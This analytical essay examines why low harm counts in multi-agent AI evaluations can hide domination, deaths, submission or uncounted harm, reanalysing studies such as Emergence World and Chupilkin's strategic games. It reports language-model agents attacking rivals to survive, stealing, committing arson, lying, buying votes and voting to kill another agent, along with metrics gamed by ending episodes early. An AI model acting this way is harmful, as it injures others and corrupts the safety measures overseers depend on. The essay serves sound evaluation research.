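# When low observed harm in multi-agent evaluations reflects domination rather than cooperation

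## What can a low harm score mean when several AI agents share a world?

In a multi-agent evaluation, researchers put several AI agents into one shared environment, usually a simulated one, and record how they treat each other. Many of these evaluations score safety with a harm metric, a number based on recorded harmful acts, such as attacks per day, total thefts, or the percentage of trials in which one agent kills another. The number can be low because the agents behave well, which is how people usually interpret it, but also because the possible victims are dead, starving somewhere out of reach, or handing over what they have before anyone needs to attack them.

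Two hypothetical runs of the same thirty-day simulation each start with ten agents that must gather energy to stay alive. In the first run, all ten are thriving on day 30. There were four minor attacks in the first week, none of them fatal, and there have been none since. In the second, one agent killed three neighbours in the first week and then held the only good energy field while the other six ran out of energy. It has been alone since day 14. Both runs score zero attacks per day over the last ten days. Averaging over the whole month is more misleading, because the thriving world scores 0.13 attacks per day and the world with a single survivor scores 0.10.

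### How the tests work

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often in pursuit of a set goal. At each step of simulated time, an agent receives an observation and picks an action from those the environment allows, and then the environment updates. An episode is a full run from the starting conditions to the end. Software logs the actions, and the harm metric is a calculation on that log.

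*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) uses a fairly typical world. Agents live on a 30-by-30 grid and see only the 5-by-5 patch around them. Moving uses two units of energy, standing still uses one, and an agent that reaches zero dies. Agents can gather energy from sources that regrow, share it, reproduce, or attack. An attack eliminates the target and gives its energy to the attacker.

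Other papers measure harm differently. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) scales the number of aggressive actions to a figure between 0 and 1. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) keeps a running count of transgressions in a simulation where four agents try to last 13 turns. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) adds up successful punches, thefts and arsons.

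The agents are mainly of two kinds. A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, by acting in the environment and adjusting towards whatever brings it the most reward over time. A language-model agent is a large language model, already trained on text, running inside software that gives it a written description of its surroundings and carries out the action it writes back. Its behavior can change greatly with the wording of that description. When Masumori and Ikegami presented a life-or-death scenario as a game, the share of trials in which OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked fell from 83.3% to 16.7%.

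We test agents together because, as Reid and colleagues put it, a collection of safe agents is no guarantee of a safe collection. They also make validity central, meaning roughly whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Validity is the problem with using a count of attacks as a measure of peace.

### Peace and its imitations

No single paper founded the study of this problem. Peace research and political philosophy supply much of the vocabulary, and ecology, medical statistics and conflict research each faced a version of the measurement problem before AI researchers did. Within AI, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A world that is peaceful because one agent dominates it does not fit easily into these categories, since the conflict is over and the dominant agent may have nobody left to collude with. Cooperation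 is also hard to measure. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) found little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness when agents' interests partly conflict, and many of the metrics it reviewed fit only one task.

For interpreting a harm metric, peace means low harm while all parties are present, can refuse one another, and can recover from losses. The thriving ten-agent world is peaceful in this sense if agents can turn down a trade without suffering for it and can rebuild their stores after losing them in a bad week.

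Domination is a relation in which one agent can interfere with another at will, whether or not it does so. The idea comes from republican political thought, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, understands political liberty as independence from arbitrary power, though philosophers still contest the interpretation. The encyclopedia's history of the idea gives the example of the American colonists, who might owe London only a penny in tax but objected that a parliament able to take that penny could also take their last one. A log of thefts would record only the penny, or nothing under a kinder ruler, even though the colonists would still be subject to the ruler's power.

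Consolidation, in which resources or control pass to one agent or a few, can happen without violence. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents running on models of different sizes work for energy, has a mild example. In its cooperative setting, almost all donations went to the two larger models, which received 28 and 31 gifts over five runs. One small agent spent 29% of its actions giving. The larger models stayed active longer on average, while some smaller agents shut down that had not done so under competition. No agent gained more energy than it spent, and the gifts could equally be described as mutual aid that went too far. Under either description, a count of attacks could not have detected the pattern.

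Submission means that a target stops resisting. Suppose an agent robs its neighbour every day for a week, and from then on the neighbour leaves half its harvest at the boundary each morning. The log no longer shows any thefts, although the first agent is still taking its neighbour's harvest.

Exclusion means keeping an agent away from resources, which may not require attacking it again. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, agents can legitimately draw on the shared battery in only one room. If a similar world also let an agent bar the door, one fight might be enough to keep another agent out. After that, the log would show the excluded agent only moving and waiting until its power ran out.

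Peace research has standard terms for the difference between a quiet world and a good one. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Galtung (1969) defined negative peace as the absence of personal violence, which is committed by an identifiable actor. He defined positive peace as the absence of structural violence, which is avoidable harm that arises from an unequal distribution of power and resources and has no single actor behind it. George Washington University's *Negative and Positive Peace Framework* points out that he popularised the distinction but was not the first to draw it. Galtung wrote that structural violence, unlike personal violence, "is silent, it does not show". He also thought that a strict enough hierarchy could end open violence between its ranks for a time, because the people at the bottom are too isolated and too awed to fight. A count of attacks therefore measures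 negative peace at best. The standard of presence, refusal and recovery is stricter than negative peace but less demanding than Galtung's positive peace, because it allows unequal shares.

### Six explanations of a low count

A low harm score can mean restraint, the explanation evaluators hope for: the agents could have harmed one another, had some reason to, and did not. Masumori and Ikegami come close to isolating restraint in a set of two-agent trials. They placed the agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source, so an agent could extend its life only at the other's expense or if the other shared energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in half. Claude-3.5-Haiku never attacked, and shared energy in 83.3% of trials. A zero attack rate in this setup is some evidence of restraint, because each agent had a target within reach and could attack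 it. But GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared, which is hard to call cooperation. The reported rates are also all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. If so, a model with a true attack rate of nearly 40% would still show no attacks about 5% of the time.

A low harm score can also mean that the agents were unable to do harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes WASP, a test of web agents in which attackers planted malicious instructions for the agents to find. The attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often lacked the skill to finish what the attacker wanted, which WASP's creators called "security by incompetence". This protection lasts only until a more capable model comes along. Of the 40 benchmarks the paper catalogues, 24 measure safety without also measuring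 useful work, so an agent that can do nothing, or refuses everything, looks as safe as a careful one. Only nine of the 40 put agents under pressure through interaction with other agents.

A low harm score may mean that an agent has no targets left. In the two-agent trials, a successful attack removes the only other agent. An agent that killed the other on the first step, took its 20 units and then stood still could survive for nearly 40 steps, with no attacks after the first step. Its record over those later steps would match that of an agent with no inclination to violence.

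Submission and exclusion are harder to spot because the targets can stay alive. The neighbour that leaves half its harvest at the boundary counts as a survivor, and so, for a while, does the agent outside the locked room. If evaluators counted surviving agents as well as attacks, they would notice that only one agent survived the imagined thirty-day run, but they would still miss submission and exclusion.

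The remaining possibility is that the score leaves out some of the harm. In the simulation by Kumar and colleagues, six agents on two teams gather materials for 40 turns, and every ten turns an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has contributed least. Two of the rule sets they tried scored 0% conflict, one telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest and the other produced by an automated search. Under both, four of the six agents had been eliminated by the end. The simulation eliminates four agents under any rules, so the eliminations are not evidence against either rule set, but the agents' behaviour determines which four are eliminated. An agent can push a rival to the bottom of the ranking by depositing materials faster, and a deposit is not an aggressive action. Under the rules from the automated search, social actions also made up only 0.9% of the total, against 62.2% in the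 comparison condition, so the 0% conflict score there may partly reflect a lack of opportunities for conflict.

Sometimes the definition of harm leaves out attacks on rivals. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) adapts the same scoring to two rival factions and counts only aggression within a faction as conflict, because it treats attacks on the other side as a legitimate strategy. That makes sense for scoring how well a faction does, but it means the conflict term doesn't measure peace. A faction that wiped out its rivals without hurting its own members would have a conflict term of zero.

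### Where each explanation enters the arithmetic

A simple identity shows what these explanations have in common:

recorded harm = exposure × hazard × share of harm recorded

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm. It can be measured in pair-days, where each pairing of a possible attacker with a possible target it can reach counts once per day. Hazard is the rate of harm per unit of exposure, here harmful acts per pair-day. The share recorded is the fraction of those acts that the metric includes. The identity is true by definition, because multiplying the three terms gives the number of recorded acts. It makes no prediction, but an evaluator who uses it has to state which term changed.

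Ten agents that can all reach one another form 90 ordered pairs, because each has nine possible targets. With a hazard of 0.02 per pair per day and complete recording, the log gains an average of 1.8 harmful acts per day. Suppose that average drops to 0.24. Any of three changes could produce this drop on its own. The agents may have become much gentler, lowering the hazard to about 0.0027. Six agents may have died, leaving four agents and 12 pairs, with the survivors exactly as violent as before. Or the agents may be doing as much harm as before, but with about 87% of it now in a form the metric leaves out.

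| Explanation | What happens in the world | Term that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Agents able to attack hold back | Hazard falls |
| Incapacity to harm | Agents try and fail, or lack the means to try | Hazard falls |
| No targets left | The possible victims are dead or gone | Exposure falls, in the end to zero |
| Submission | Targets give way before an attack | Hazard falls; the share recorded falls too if forced handovers pass as gifts |
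| Exclusion | Targets live on, out of reach of rivals and resources | Exposure falls |
| Uncounted channel | Harm continues in a form the metric omits | Share recorded falls |

In three of the six explanations, harm is low because the hazard is low, so even a correct estimate of the hazard cannot distinguish restraint from weakness or surrender. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as how a capable agent treats a weak one or what happens to a target that refuses.

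The split between the terms also depends on how the evaluator defines exposure. Suppose she counts all living agents instead of only those within reach of one another. The agent starving outside the locked room then still adds to the exposure, but nobody attacks it, so the estimated hazard falls and exclusion is counted as restraint.

When exposure reaches zero, the hazard is undefined because it is zero acts divided by zero opportunities. The last ten days of the lone survivor's run therefore contain no information about whether that agent would attack again. Adding a second agent to its world on day 31 would make the hazard measurable again.

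## Why does harm stop when a simulation reaches a state it cannot leave?

In the run with the lone survivor, nothing could change after day 14 because the rules had no way to bring the other agents back. The log shows zero harm for every day after that. A state that a simulation can enter but never leave is called an absorbing state. Standard probability theory gives the expected time to reach such a state and the expected harm before then.

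### Markov chains

A Markov chain models something that moves between states in steps, where the chances for the next step depend only on the present state. For example, a small society might have three states. In calm, nobody attacks. In a feud, the agents make two attacks per round on average. In collapse, everyone is dead. The table gives the chance of moving in one round from the state on the left to the state at the top.

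| | Calm | Feud | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Feud | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Collapse | 0 | 0 | 1 |

LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* defines an absorbing state as one that is impossible to leave, so the probability of staying in it is 1. Collapse is an absorbing state. Calm and feud are transient states, which means the society may return to them many times but eventually leaves both for good. The risk of collapse is only 1 in 100 per round of feuding, but feuds keep recurring, so collapse is certain in the long run.

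Language-model agents do not fit the definition neatly, because an agent may respond to an attack it remembers from twenty rounds ago. An accurate chain would have to include the agents' memories in the present state. The chains here omit memory to keep the arithmetic short.

### Expected time and expected harm

Let Q be the part of the table that covers moves between transient states, here the four numbers for calm and feud. Multiplying Q by itself k times gives the chance that the society is in each transient state after k rounds. Adding these chances over all rounds gives the expected number of rounds it spends in each state before collapse. The sum behaves like the geometric series 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and its matrix version is

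N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and the exponent −1 stands for the matrix inverse. N is the fundamental matrix. For this society it has the following entries, with the row totals added.

| Starting state | Expected rounds in calm | Expected rounds in feud | Expected rounds before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 510 | 100 | 610 |
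| Feud | 500 | 100 | 600 |

Collapse can only follow a round of feuding, and each such round has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to it. The society therefore goes through an average of 100 feuding rounds before it collapses.

Expected harm is the sum, over all states, of the expected rounds in each state times the harm per round there. Starting from calm, that gives 510 × 0 + 100 × 2 = 200 attacks. A test of 5,000 rounds would record about 0.04 attacks per round, and a test of 50,000 rounds about 0.004. The agents behave identically in both tests, but the longer one has more rounds without attacks at the end.

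### Ten agents who fight to the last

Suppose ten agents share a world, and each surviving pair has a 1% chance per round of a fight that kills one of the two. Ten agents form 45 pairs, half the 90 ordered pairs in the earlier example, because each fight involves both members. If at most one agent dies per round, the chance of a death in the first round is 45 × 0.01 = 0.45. When two agents remain, there is only one pair, and the chance is 0.01. The chance of a death has fallen by a factor of 45, although no agent has become less aggressive.

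With k agents alive there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the world spends an average of 200/(k(k − 1)) rounds at that size. Those averages are the entries of N in the row for ten agents. Each fraction 1/(k(k − 1)) equals 1/(k − 1) − 1/k, so in the sum from k = 2 to k = 10 nearly everything cancels, and the expected time to a sole survivor is

(2/0.01) × (1 − 1/10) = 180 rounds.

Most of the killing comes early. The number of agents falls from ten to five in an average of 20 rounds, while the last two survivors coexist for an average of 100 rounds. Every run that reaches its end contains exactly nine deaths, so aggression affects only how quickly they occur.

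This has an odd effect on scoring, which appears when the population is compared with a second one whose hazard is one-tenth as high, at 0.001 per pair per round. Running both chains forward gives these average deaths per round.

| What the evaluator measures | Hazard 0.01 | Hazard 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–20 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Rounds 301–1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0033 |
| All 1,000 rounds | 0.0090 | 0.0080 |

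An evaluator who measures only the first 20 rounds correctly finds that one population is violent and the other much milder. Averaging over all 1,000 rounds shows a difference of about 12%, although the true difference is tenfold, because most of the possible victims in both populations are dead by then. Measuring only after round 300, perhaps to let the simulation settle, reverses the ranking, with the milder population scoring about nineteen times worse. By then, 88% of the violent population's runs are down to a single agent, while the milder population still has more than four agents on average, so deaths continue there.

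Dividing deaths by pair-rounds, the exposure measure from the identity above, recovers 0.01 and 0.001 in all three windows. However, the late window has very little data for the aggressive population because few of that population's runs still contain a pair.

The example assumes a constant hazard, holding aggression fixed so that any change in the score must come from the number of agents left. In a real simulation, a winner may grow stronger with each kill, or the survivors may learn to avoid one another.

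### Behaviour before absorption

An evaluator can also use the quasi-stationary distribution to describe how a world behaves before it reaches an absorbing state. This distribution is the long-run share of time the world spends in each state, given that it has not yet been absorbed. Mathematicians use it for processes such as animal populations, where extinction is certain in the model but may be very distant.

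In the society of calm and feud, the quasi-stationary shares are 84% calm and 16% feud. A society that has not collapsed therefore has about 0.33 attacks per round, eight times the 5,000-round average of 0.04. Its chance of collapsing is steady at about 0.0016 per round. These two numbers describe the society better than any average that includes the rounds after collapse, and neither depends on how long the evaluator ran the simulation.

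The quasi-stationary figure is better to report when a world settles into a pattern quickly and then keeps to it for a long time. The three-state society does this, settling within a few rounds and lasting for about 600, but the ten-agent world does not. Its quasi-stationary distribution puts all the weight on the state with two surviving agents, where the chance of a death is 1% per round. This accurately describes the final standoff, but eight of the nine deaths would already have happened by then.

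Conditioning on survival also discards runs. At round 300, only 12% of the aggressive ten-agent runs still have more than one agent, so a report on those runs alone would have survivorship bias. Reporting the share of runs still going alongside the conditional figure guards against this.

### Test rules that create absorbing states

Permanent death is the most common rule that creates an absorbing state, meaning one the simulation cannot leave. Agents in *Emergence World* can also die during the test. A rule that allowed contracts of permanent submission would create another absorbing state, but with every agent alive. In other tests, the designers schedule the ending in advance.

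The six-agent society of Kumar and colleagues loses one agent to elimination every ten turns. If every agent could reach every other, the number of ordered pairs of agents would fall from 30 in the first ten turns to 20, then 12, then 6. If aggression per pair stayed constant, the last quarter of the run would contain a fifth as much conflict as the first. The elimination schedule alone would therefore produce a falling conflict curve.

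The schedule also limits the stability score, which Kumar and colleagues compute as 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict, with a floor of zero. At most two of the six agents can survive, so the score cannot exceed 0.6. Three of the four rule sets reached exactly that survival rate, so the survival term separates only the fourth, which told agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and put their own survival first. An attack there has a 25% chance of killing its target, and under those rules no agents were alive at the end. The conflict term also set this population apart, reaching its maximum of 100%, because it counts aggressive acts over the whole run rather than only at the end. But it stops rising at ten acts per run, so a society that destroyed itself in ten acts would have the same conflict term as one that fought on through fifty.

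In the games Chupilkin (2026) ran for *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, the first attack ends the game. The study covered 320 games with four language models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, every agent chooses to attack or do nothing, and a game without an attack stops after ten periods. An agent does best by attacking a passive opponent, second best when both hold back, third best when both attack, and worst when it is attacked while passive. In the baseline, with two agents who did not know the number of periods, 65% of games ended in war. Adding a third agent raised the share to 81.3%, and adding a channel for public messages lowered it to 42.5%. When Chupilkin told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in war.

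The timing of wars affects any score that counts violence per period. Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 broke out in period 1, a war rate of 64%. The remaining 29 games played 253 further periods between them with only one war, in period 2, a rate of 0.4% per period. An evaluator who skipped the first period as a warm-up would report near-perfect peace, even though nearly two thirds of the games ended in war. Chupilkin avoids this problem by reporting the share of games that end in war, which later peaceful periods cannot lower.

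Ending the game at the first attack may affect behaviour as well as measurement, since the victim can't retaliate. One reason GPT-5 gave for attacking was that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". These games are therefore good evidence about readiness to strike first. Nearly half of the baseline wars had only one attacker, but the games provide no evidence about what would happen afterwards, such as whether the victor would dominate the loser.

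### Episodes cut short

The clearest documented cases in which ending an episode lowers its recorded harm come from tests of single agents. Safe reinforcement learning trains agents to earn reward while keeping harm within a limit. The environment assigns a cost to each unsafe step, and the usual safety score is the total cost per episode. An episode that ends early has fewer steps that can add to this total.

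Designers often have good reason to end episodes early. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) does so during training because there is little point in exploring what happens after an agent exceeds the safety limit, and shorter episodes require less data. *HASARD* (2025), a set of game-like tests, has a "hard" setting that ends the episode at the first violation. In one of its worlds, touching lava is fatal in this setting, whereas in the "soft" setting it only reduces the agent's health. Ending the episode suits tasks where even one violation is unacceptable. But it limits each episode to one violation, so an agent that jumps into the lava immediately gets the same count as one that slips after a long and careful run.

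Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, found a case where such totals mislead. They trained a simulated one-legged robot that received a penalty for each time step above a speed limit and whose episodes could end early. During the first third of training, the algorithm TRPO-Lag had consistently lower penalty totals than SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter. Eckel and colleagues therefore measured the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe time steps as a fraction of the episode's length. On the worst tenth of values, TRPO-Lag scored 0.85 and SAC-LB 0.76, so TRPO-Lag did worse on this measure.

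The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks. The measure takes the worst episode in each batch, and TRPO-Lag's batches held ten episodes while SAC-LB's held one, so part of the gap may come from taking the worst of ten. The order also changed back later in training, and TRPO-Lag had the lower cost per step over the whole of training, 0.17 against 0.73. The case does show that a low total cost can occur with short episodes, and that the total alone cannot show whether it is low because of a low cost per step or because the episodes were short.

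The evidence from driving is stronger because it compares the same model with and without early stopping. CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard. Its driving score used to multiply the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrank with every infraction. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what this rewards. If the penalty factor shrinks to a fraction I of its value with each kilometre, and the route is L kilometres long, a car that stops after a share x of the route can expect a score of about

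100 × x × I^(xL)

which peaks at x = 1/(L × ln(1/I)). With their estimates, I = 0.43 and L = 10.3, the best share is 11.5%, or 1.18 kilometres. They then made their car stop early. Its completion fell from 68.5% of the route to 11.5%, and its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. The driving had not improved at all.

The CARLA Leaderboard's organizers acknowledged that participants were looking for the best moment to stop, and changed the formula in March 2025. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) gives the new penalty factor as 1/(1 + the weighted number of infractions). If infractions come at a steady rate, the score has the form x/(1 + ax), where x is route completion. This rises with x for any positive a, so stopping early no longer raises the score.

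Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, penalising infractions per kilometre instead of in total. With rates, however, the choice of denominator can change the conclusion. In *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, the share of episodes with at least one violation rose from 12% on the simplest tasks to 60% on the longest. But time in unsafe states fell with task length when divided by the number of times a safety rule applied, because rules apply more often in long tasks. The benchmark reports both versions.

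Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, still add up cost only until the episode ends. They are mainly concerned with averages that hide very bad episodes. On one task, their agent's mean cost was 20, within the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 204. Looking at the worst episodes does not correct for early endings, because an episode that stops early will rarely have one of the highest totals. Their other precaution helps more. They report reward alongside cost because a policy can lower its cost by ceasing to do the task.

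In all these cases the agent's own episode ends. In a multi-agent world, an agent can lower the count of later harms by ending another agent's participation, and may collect the victim's resources. The driving results show that people will exploit an ending that improves a score, but they are not evidence that agents in a shared world have learned to do so.

### Absorbing states worth reaching

Some absorbing states are good, such as a permanent truce. Suppose the society of calm and feud has a truce as a fourth state, and each calm round has a 0.2% chance of leading to it (lowering the chance of staying calm to 89.8%). Multiplying the new N by the chances of moving into each absorbing state gives a 50.5% probability of ending in truce and 49.5% of ending in collapse. Attacks stop for good in both, so about half of the zeros in the late rounds come from societies at peace and half from dead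 ones. An evaluator who knows only that a run has reached an absorbing state can't tell which kind it is, so the log has to record the state itself, including who is alive and what they hold.

A state can last because the rules make it permanent or because agents could leave it but don't. A dead agent cannot return, whatever anyone wants. A truce is closer to peace if its members keep it while remaining free to break it. Chupilkin's games with public messages come close to this. GPT-5 agents proposed their own rules, such as announcing any attack one period ahead. Of the 80 games, 33 ended in war in the first period. The other 47 continued with both agents present and able to attack in every period, and 46 of them reached the end without a war. That is one breakdown in 415 periods of play. Ten periods is a short test, and one breakdown is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but the result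 suggests truces that last for hundreds of periods without being permanent.

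## What happens to the count when agents die during the test?

Chupilkin's ten-period games are too short for any agent to starve. In *Emergence World*, agents live together for 15 days and can die on any day. Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI ran five copies of one simulated town, each with ten agents. In four of the towns, a single language model controlled all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, the mixed world, Gemini and Grok controlled three agents each, and Claude and GPT-5-mini controlled two each. Roles, rules, tools and starting resources were the same in all five towns.

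### Ways to die and ways to count

Agents in the town constantly lose energy and die when it reaches zero. They recharge at home, which costs compute credits, the local currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more at a regular grant ceremony, where agents present their recent work and vote on who deserves payment. Agents can also receive credits as gifts or steal them. A theft takes all the victim's credits, up to ten. Setting fire to a building empties it for four hours.

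The agents' instructions call violence criminal and theft illegal, but they also mention punching as one way to restore "influence", another need that declines over time. The description of the "conflict mediator" role recommends physical confrontations. Agents in this town therefore have the means and some encouragement to do harm, so a count of zero is more informative here than in a world without temptation.

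Agents can die only by running out of energy or by being removed in a vote, which takes 70% approval. Punches do not kill them. Neither kind of death counts as a crime. If a thief took an agent's last credits and the victim starved two days later, the crime count would rise by one for the theft but would not rise for the death. A vote to remove an agent is lawful, so it doesn't raise the count either. Wallstreetcn's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a news item drawing on Bloomberg, describes a follow-up experiment, Emergence World 2, in which agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to kill another agent.

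Akkil and colleagues score each world on eleven indicators, four of which matter here. M1 is the number of agents alive at the end, plus any new agents the town votes to create (no town created any). M2 is the running total of successful punches, thefts and arsons. For the economy, M8 reports the Gini coefficient of credits, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent in a large population holds everything. It also reports the number of credits agents voluntarily give each other per agent per day. M10 covers "soft violations" such as lying and vote-buying, which agents commit through ordinary speech. A language model flagged possible cases among 70,489 logged actions, and the researchers checked the flags against the credit ledger and other records.

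M2 is a running total rather than a rate, so that bursts and plateaus stay visible. That is reasonable for a graph, but comparing worlds by their final totals is misleading because all the agents in two of the five worlds had died well before day 15.

### Three denominators

Akkil and colleagues published the crime totals below on their company's website. The rates per agent-day follow from these totals and the survival times, and the rates per 100 actions come from the paper.

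| World | Crimes | Alive at the end | Crimes per agent-day | Crimes per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within about 7 days) | at least 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Grok | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | at least 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | at least 3.0 | 0.04 to 4.2, depending on the model |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 4.55 | 5.3 |

The Grok world had 183 crimes and the Gemini world had 683, but the whole difference comes from the Grok agents having died early. The ten Gemini agents lived for all 15 days, a total of 150 agent-days. The ten Grok agents were all dead after four days, so they had at most 40. That works out to 4.55 crimes per agent-day for Gemini and at least 4.6 for Grok. If the Grok agents had all lived to day 15 and kept up that rate, they would have committed about 686 crimes, slightly more than the Gemini agents did.

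If the Grok run lasted four days, its rate of 4.6 is a minimum, because some agents presumably died before the fourth day. If the ten had died off steadily, they would have lived only 20 agent-days and the rate would be 9.2, twice Gemini's. But the daily log in the paper has entries for the Grok world on six calendar dates, so the run may have lasted a little longer than four days. Fifty agent-days would give a rate of 3.7. The crime count also varies between accounts, with Moneywise reporting 204 for the Grok world. The two worlds are therefore too close to rank by agent-day, though none of these adjustments restores the nearly fourfold gap in the totals.

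The order reverses per action, with crimes making up 4.6% of actions for Grok and 5.3% for Gemini. An action is one use of a tool, such as sending a message, walking somewhere or throwing a punch. If these percentages use the same crime totals, Grok agents took about 100 actions per day and Gemini agents about 86, enough to explain the reversal.

Which figure to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The total is the amount of crime in the town over two weeks, and would suit someone who had to pay for the damage. Crimes per agent-day describe the amount of crime around a living agent on a typical day, which is closer to what people mean by a dangerous place. Crimes per action estimate how likely a model is to choose a crime at its next decision. This rate is useful for comparing models, but an agent could lower it by writing twice as many diary entries, without doing less harm.

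Comparing worlds over the same dates, while every agent is still taking part, also avoids the need for a denominator. The paper's daily log comes from an automated classifier that also counts attempts, lies and mentions of crimes, so its numbers are higher than M2. Over the six dates on which the Grok world was active, the classifier counted 414 violations there and 195 in the Gemini world. On this evidence, Grok's agents behaved about twice as badly early on. Gemini's agents caught up because they survived longer and their behavior got worse over time.

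There is little evidence that the Grok agents killed each other. Thefts could have left victims unable to recharge, but one agent, Mira, was not short of money. It had about 15 credits when it announced that it was dying and asked for one more, and it never recharged. Whatever the cause of the deaths, no agent was left to dominate the others, so the low total reflects collapse, which is a different failure from the lone survivor's victory in the thirty-day example.

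### Why crime levelled off in the mixed world

In the mixed world the crime count rose steeply and then went nearly flat. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have become saturated or that the population may have developed some internal restraint. On the company's website, they connect the plateau, which they date to after 8 April, with the deaths of seven agents. Deaths can flatten the count by removing victims or by removing criminals, and the difference matters because the aggressors are still there if it was the victims who died.

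Two agents running on Gemini, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations (91%) in the paper's breakdown by agent. Both were among the seven agents that died, according to *The AI Experiment That Ended With Death*, from Stansberry Research's investment newsletter. The newsletter isn't careful (it assigns two agents to each company's model, when Gemini and Grok had three), but it does give an order of events. It reports that three agents ran out of energy and died on day 4, after a change in economic policy. Flora and Mira then burned down public buildings and ran the town for a while through arson, theft and assault. Mira voted for her own removal near the end.

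Tyl (2026), in *Five Worlds, Five Fates*, places Mira's removal in the Gemini world, which cannot be right because all ten agents there survived.

The loss of potential victims does not explain the plateau well. Crime kept rising for about a week after the first three deaths. If all the deaths had been among the other agents, Flora and Mira would have had three neighbours left, giving each of them four possible targets instead of nine. At a constant rate per target, their punches and thefts would have fallen by 56%, far too little to produce a plateau. Their arsons, which made up 53 of their 216 violations, need not have fallen at all, because burning down an empty building requires no victim.

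The timing is roughly consistent with crime falling because the criminals died. On day 12, around 9 April, Flora burned 12 buildings. Another agent published a statistical post that day covering five agents, which may mean that five were alive. Three were alive at the end. If the last two to die were Flora and Mira, their deaths would have ended nearly all the town's crime. The classifier's broader count is consistent with this: it rose by 34 to 61 a day from 9 to 12 April, then by three in total over the last two dates. The exact dates of Flora's and Mira's deaths, which should be recoverable from the run's logs, would settle whether the timing matches.

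Kade and Lovely, the two agents running on Claude, were among the survivors and had committed three violations in 8,168 actions over the whole run. The town grew calmer, but its members did not necessarily become gentler, because those who remained had been fairly gentle all along. This is a selection effect, in which a group's average rate can fall simply because the members with high rates leave first. The suggestion of internal restraint is partly right if it refers to the group, since voting to remove Mira was a form of law enforcement, although the crime count leaves out the resulting death.

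The argument depends on a total of 237, but the company's own total for the same world was 352. Akkil and colleagues count intimidation under M2 in the project's online documentation, whereas the paper restricts M2 to punches, thefts and arsons, so the larger total might include threats. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 237 seems to include at least one threat too. The paper's breakdown gives Kade three violations, which its narrative of the same episode describes as two thefts and one act of intimidation. The paper also gives Flora 28 arsons in one place and 56 in another. Using the higher number would add 28 and bring the total to 265, still 87 below the company's.

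Assuming both figures describe the same run, Flora and Mira would still account for 61% of the total even if other agents committed all 115 missing crimes.

### Two crimes and ten deaths

The GPT-5-mini world recorded two crimes, and all ten agents were dead within about a week. The deaths don't explain the low count, though Gizmodo suggested they might. At the same rate, ten agents living for the full 15 days would have committed about four crimes. To match Gemini's rate with only two crimes, all ten would have had to die about an hour into the run.

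The better explanation is that these agents did very little. Based on the percentage in the table, the whole population took about 500 actions, or roughly seven per agent per day, compared with 86 for Gemini. They didn't vote on either of the two proposals before them, and they failed to do what was necessary to stay alive. Death by neglect is a serious failure, but it isn't domination, because no agent gained from it. Of the six explanations, incapacity mostly accounts for the low count here, with lost exposure contributing later.

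The paper classifies the GPT-5-mini world as "dysfunction without governance", a category whose definition requires an intact population. But fewer than half of that world's agents were still operating, which meets the paper's own criterion for collapse.

### The town without crime

There is strong evidence that the Claude world was peaceful. All ten agents survived, none committed a crime in 15 days, and the town adopted 32 new constitutional articles. Its Gini coefficient of 0.48 was the lowest of the three worlds with survivors, compared with 0.51 for Gemini and 0.59 for the mixed world. But Akkil and colleagues consider an economy healthy when its Gini coefficient is under 0.40 and agents give more than one credit per agent per day. The Claude world's Gini coefficient was too high, and its agents gave only 0.81 credits per agent per day.

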